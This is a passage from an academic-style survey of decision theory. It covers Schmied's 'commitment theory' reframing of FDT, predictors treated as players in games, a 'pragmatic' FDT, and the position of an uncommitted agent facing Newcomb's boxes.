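If the dispute is about commitments, FDT might be easier to accept as a theory of which ones to make, as Elias Schmied proposes in the 2026 post that reframes it as "commitment theory". Almost everyone agrees that an agent should commit in advance to refusing blackmail from a good predictor, since the predictor will then have no reason to try it. Schmied suggests making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. An agent who makes this "great commitment" will, he says, act as FDT recommends. On this proposal, decision theory still studies which choices are rational, and commitment theory studies how people should force their future selves to choose irrationally.

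A hitchhiker who follows this theory would rather keep her $1,000 once she reaches the city. She pays because of the commitment she made before she went into the desert, which is also why the driver rescued her. Schmied thinks people can bind themselves like this because they already do something similar on a small scale, as when someone resolves at night to get up early and then does. He describes the motive as loyalty to one's past self, and says it is an empirical question whether it could be strong enough to make someone take the box with the bomb.

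The proposal makes FDT's advice less mysterious and gives a simple answer to the critic who asked how anyone becomes an agent who follows it. Schmied calls the great commitment "tautologically good", but it isn't by CDT's standards. In a version of Elga's Newcomb problem about the past, a woman wins $1,000,000 if the state of the universe a minute ago implied that she would now raise her hand, and $1,000 if she keeps it down. If she made the great commitment last year, she raises her hand and collects the million. If she is only now thinking of making it, a causal decision theorist will tell her that it is too late to affect that past state and that the commitment would cost her $1,000. By CDT's standards, she should commit only with respect to forecasts that nobody has made yet.

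Schmied replies that this hardly matters for human beings, because nobody has been predicting them in enough detail. That is a good practical reason to ignore the gap, but it does not apply in Newcomb's problem, where somebody has predicted the agent in that much detail. Schmied also does not regard commitment theory as the final truth. He thinks a full justification of FDT cannot avoid metaphysics, and offers commitment theory as something sceptics could accept sooner.

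Wei Dai objected that the proposal gives up too much. He would prefer an account of rationality on which people should do what is rational, and he doesn't want to concede that they should make themselves irrational until such an account has been ruled out. Another commenter on the post asked whether someone who follows FDT should still obey it if she ends up in a situation it was supposed to prevent, and answered no. Schmied, who considers himself a supporter of FDT, agreed that its supporters should answer this question.

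### Predictors as players in a game

Halperin asks why decision theorists treat the predictor as part of the background rather than as a player in a game. Weber (2016) makes the predictor a player with his own payoffs in *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox*, and connects the problem with commitment and time consistency. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the predictor is always right about the agent, except in the case of some agents who like risk. With them, the predictor may be unable to guarantee a correct forecast without threats that he would not carry out.

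A recent defence of FDT also treats a predictor as a player if it acts on what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. Such a predictor resembles the proposer in the ultimatum game, who offers another player a share of a sum of money. If the other player rejects the offer, both get nothing, so a proposer who expects a greedy offer to fail makes a fairer one. Similarly, a criminal might attack a company's computers only if he predicts that it will pay a ransom, so he will rarely attack a company with a policy of refusing. If he wrongly predicts that such a company will pay, it loses its data. The defence accepts that loss as a consequence of a good policy, and makes the same point about MacAskill's bomb.

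The comparison with games makes such losses look less bizarre, but it doesn't show that the company should refuse once the attack has happened. In the ultimatum game, a player who moves last and will never play again does better by accepting any positive offer. Her threat to reject a low offer is believable only if she has bound herself to it or cares about something besides money. Game theorists therefore have to specify who can commit, and when, before they can predict the outcome of such a game.

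The same defence proposes a "pragmatic" version of FDT that avoids logical counterfactuals. An agent who follows it starts with the act that CDT recommends. She then looks for a process in the world that matches her own decision procedure, such as a predictor's simulation of her. She judges whether the match is real by ordinary means, such as comparing code, running tests or checking the predictor's record. She chooses for both processes at once if she expects to do better that way, allowing for the chance that the match is not real. Otherwise she follows CDT.

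Her choice then depends on how the predictor works. If he expects all Scots to take one box and all English people to take both, a Scot should take both, because he considers only her nationality. If he runs a faithful simulation, she should take one box. If she is clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation, she should take one box inside it and both boxes outside it, and leave with $1,001,000. This last case limits what Viger and colleagues say about changing one's mind, because a last-minute switch fails only if the predictor can foresee what prompts it.

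The pragmatic version also requires that the agent be able to carry out the winning policy. The hitchhiker would do best to seem completely trustworthy and then keep her money, but she may not be a good enough liar. She may be able to make herself willing to pay by dwelling on how grateful she is to the driver. This requirement is a sensible limit on advice for people still in the desert, but it gives less guidance to someone already at Newcomb's boxes. She can easily take one box, but CDT and FDT disagree about whether doing so counts as carrying out the policy that the predictor examined.

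### The agent who never committed

Causal decision theorists and defenders of FDT can agree on what the engineer should do, and on what an agent who can bind herself in time should do. Schwarz describes Yudkowsky and Soares as judging a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent, which is a natural standard for anyone who can still choose a pattern. An agent who reaches the boxes without having made a commitment can choose only a single act. Schmidtz and Wright imagine her leaving with the opaque box under her arm when someone runs up and offers her $1,000. They think it is uncontroversial that she should accept.

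There may be some, because "uncommitted" can mean two things. It can mean that she has never made a promise or put a lock on a box, or that nothing about her yet indicates what she will do. An agent who faces an accurate predictor may be uncommitted in the first sense but not in the second.

Suppose an adviser waits beside the boxes and persuades everyone who arrives undecided. If the predictor foresees her advice, people she persuades to take one box will nearly always find the million, and people she persuades to take both will nearly always find an empty box. She should therefore be known for recommending one box, since her reputation influences the forecasts. If the predictor knows nothing about her, her advice is unconnected to the boxes' contents, and she should recommend both, as Viger and colleagues would to the contestant's friend.

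In the first case, the adviser resembles the engineer, because her habits shape forecasts that the predictor has not yet made. Her client is in a different position, because she chooses whether to follow the advice after the forecast exists. A causal decision theorist will say that ignoring the advice would gain her $1,000. A defender of FDT will say that if she had been going to ignore it, the predictor would have foreseen that too and left the box empty. They disagree about claim (c), and they would still disagree if the client had never had a chance to commit herself to anything.
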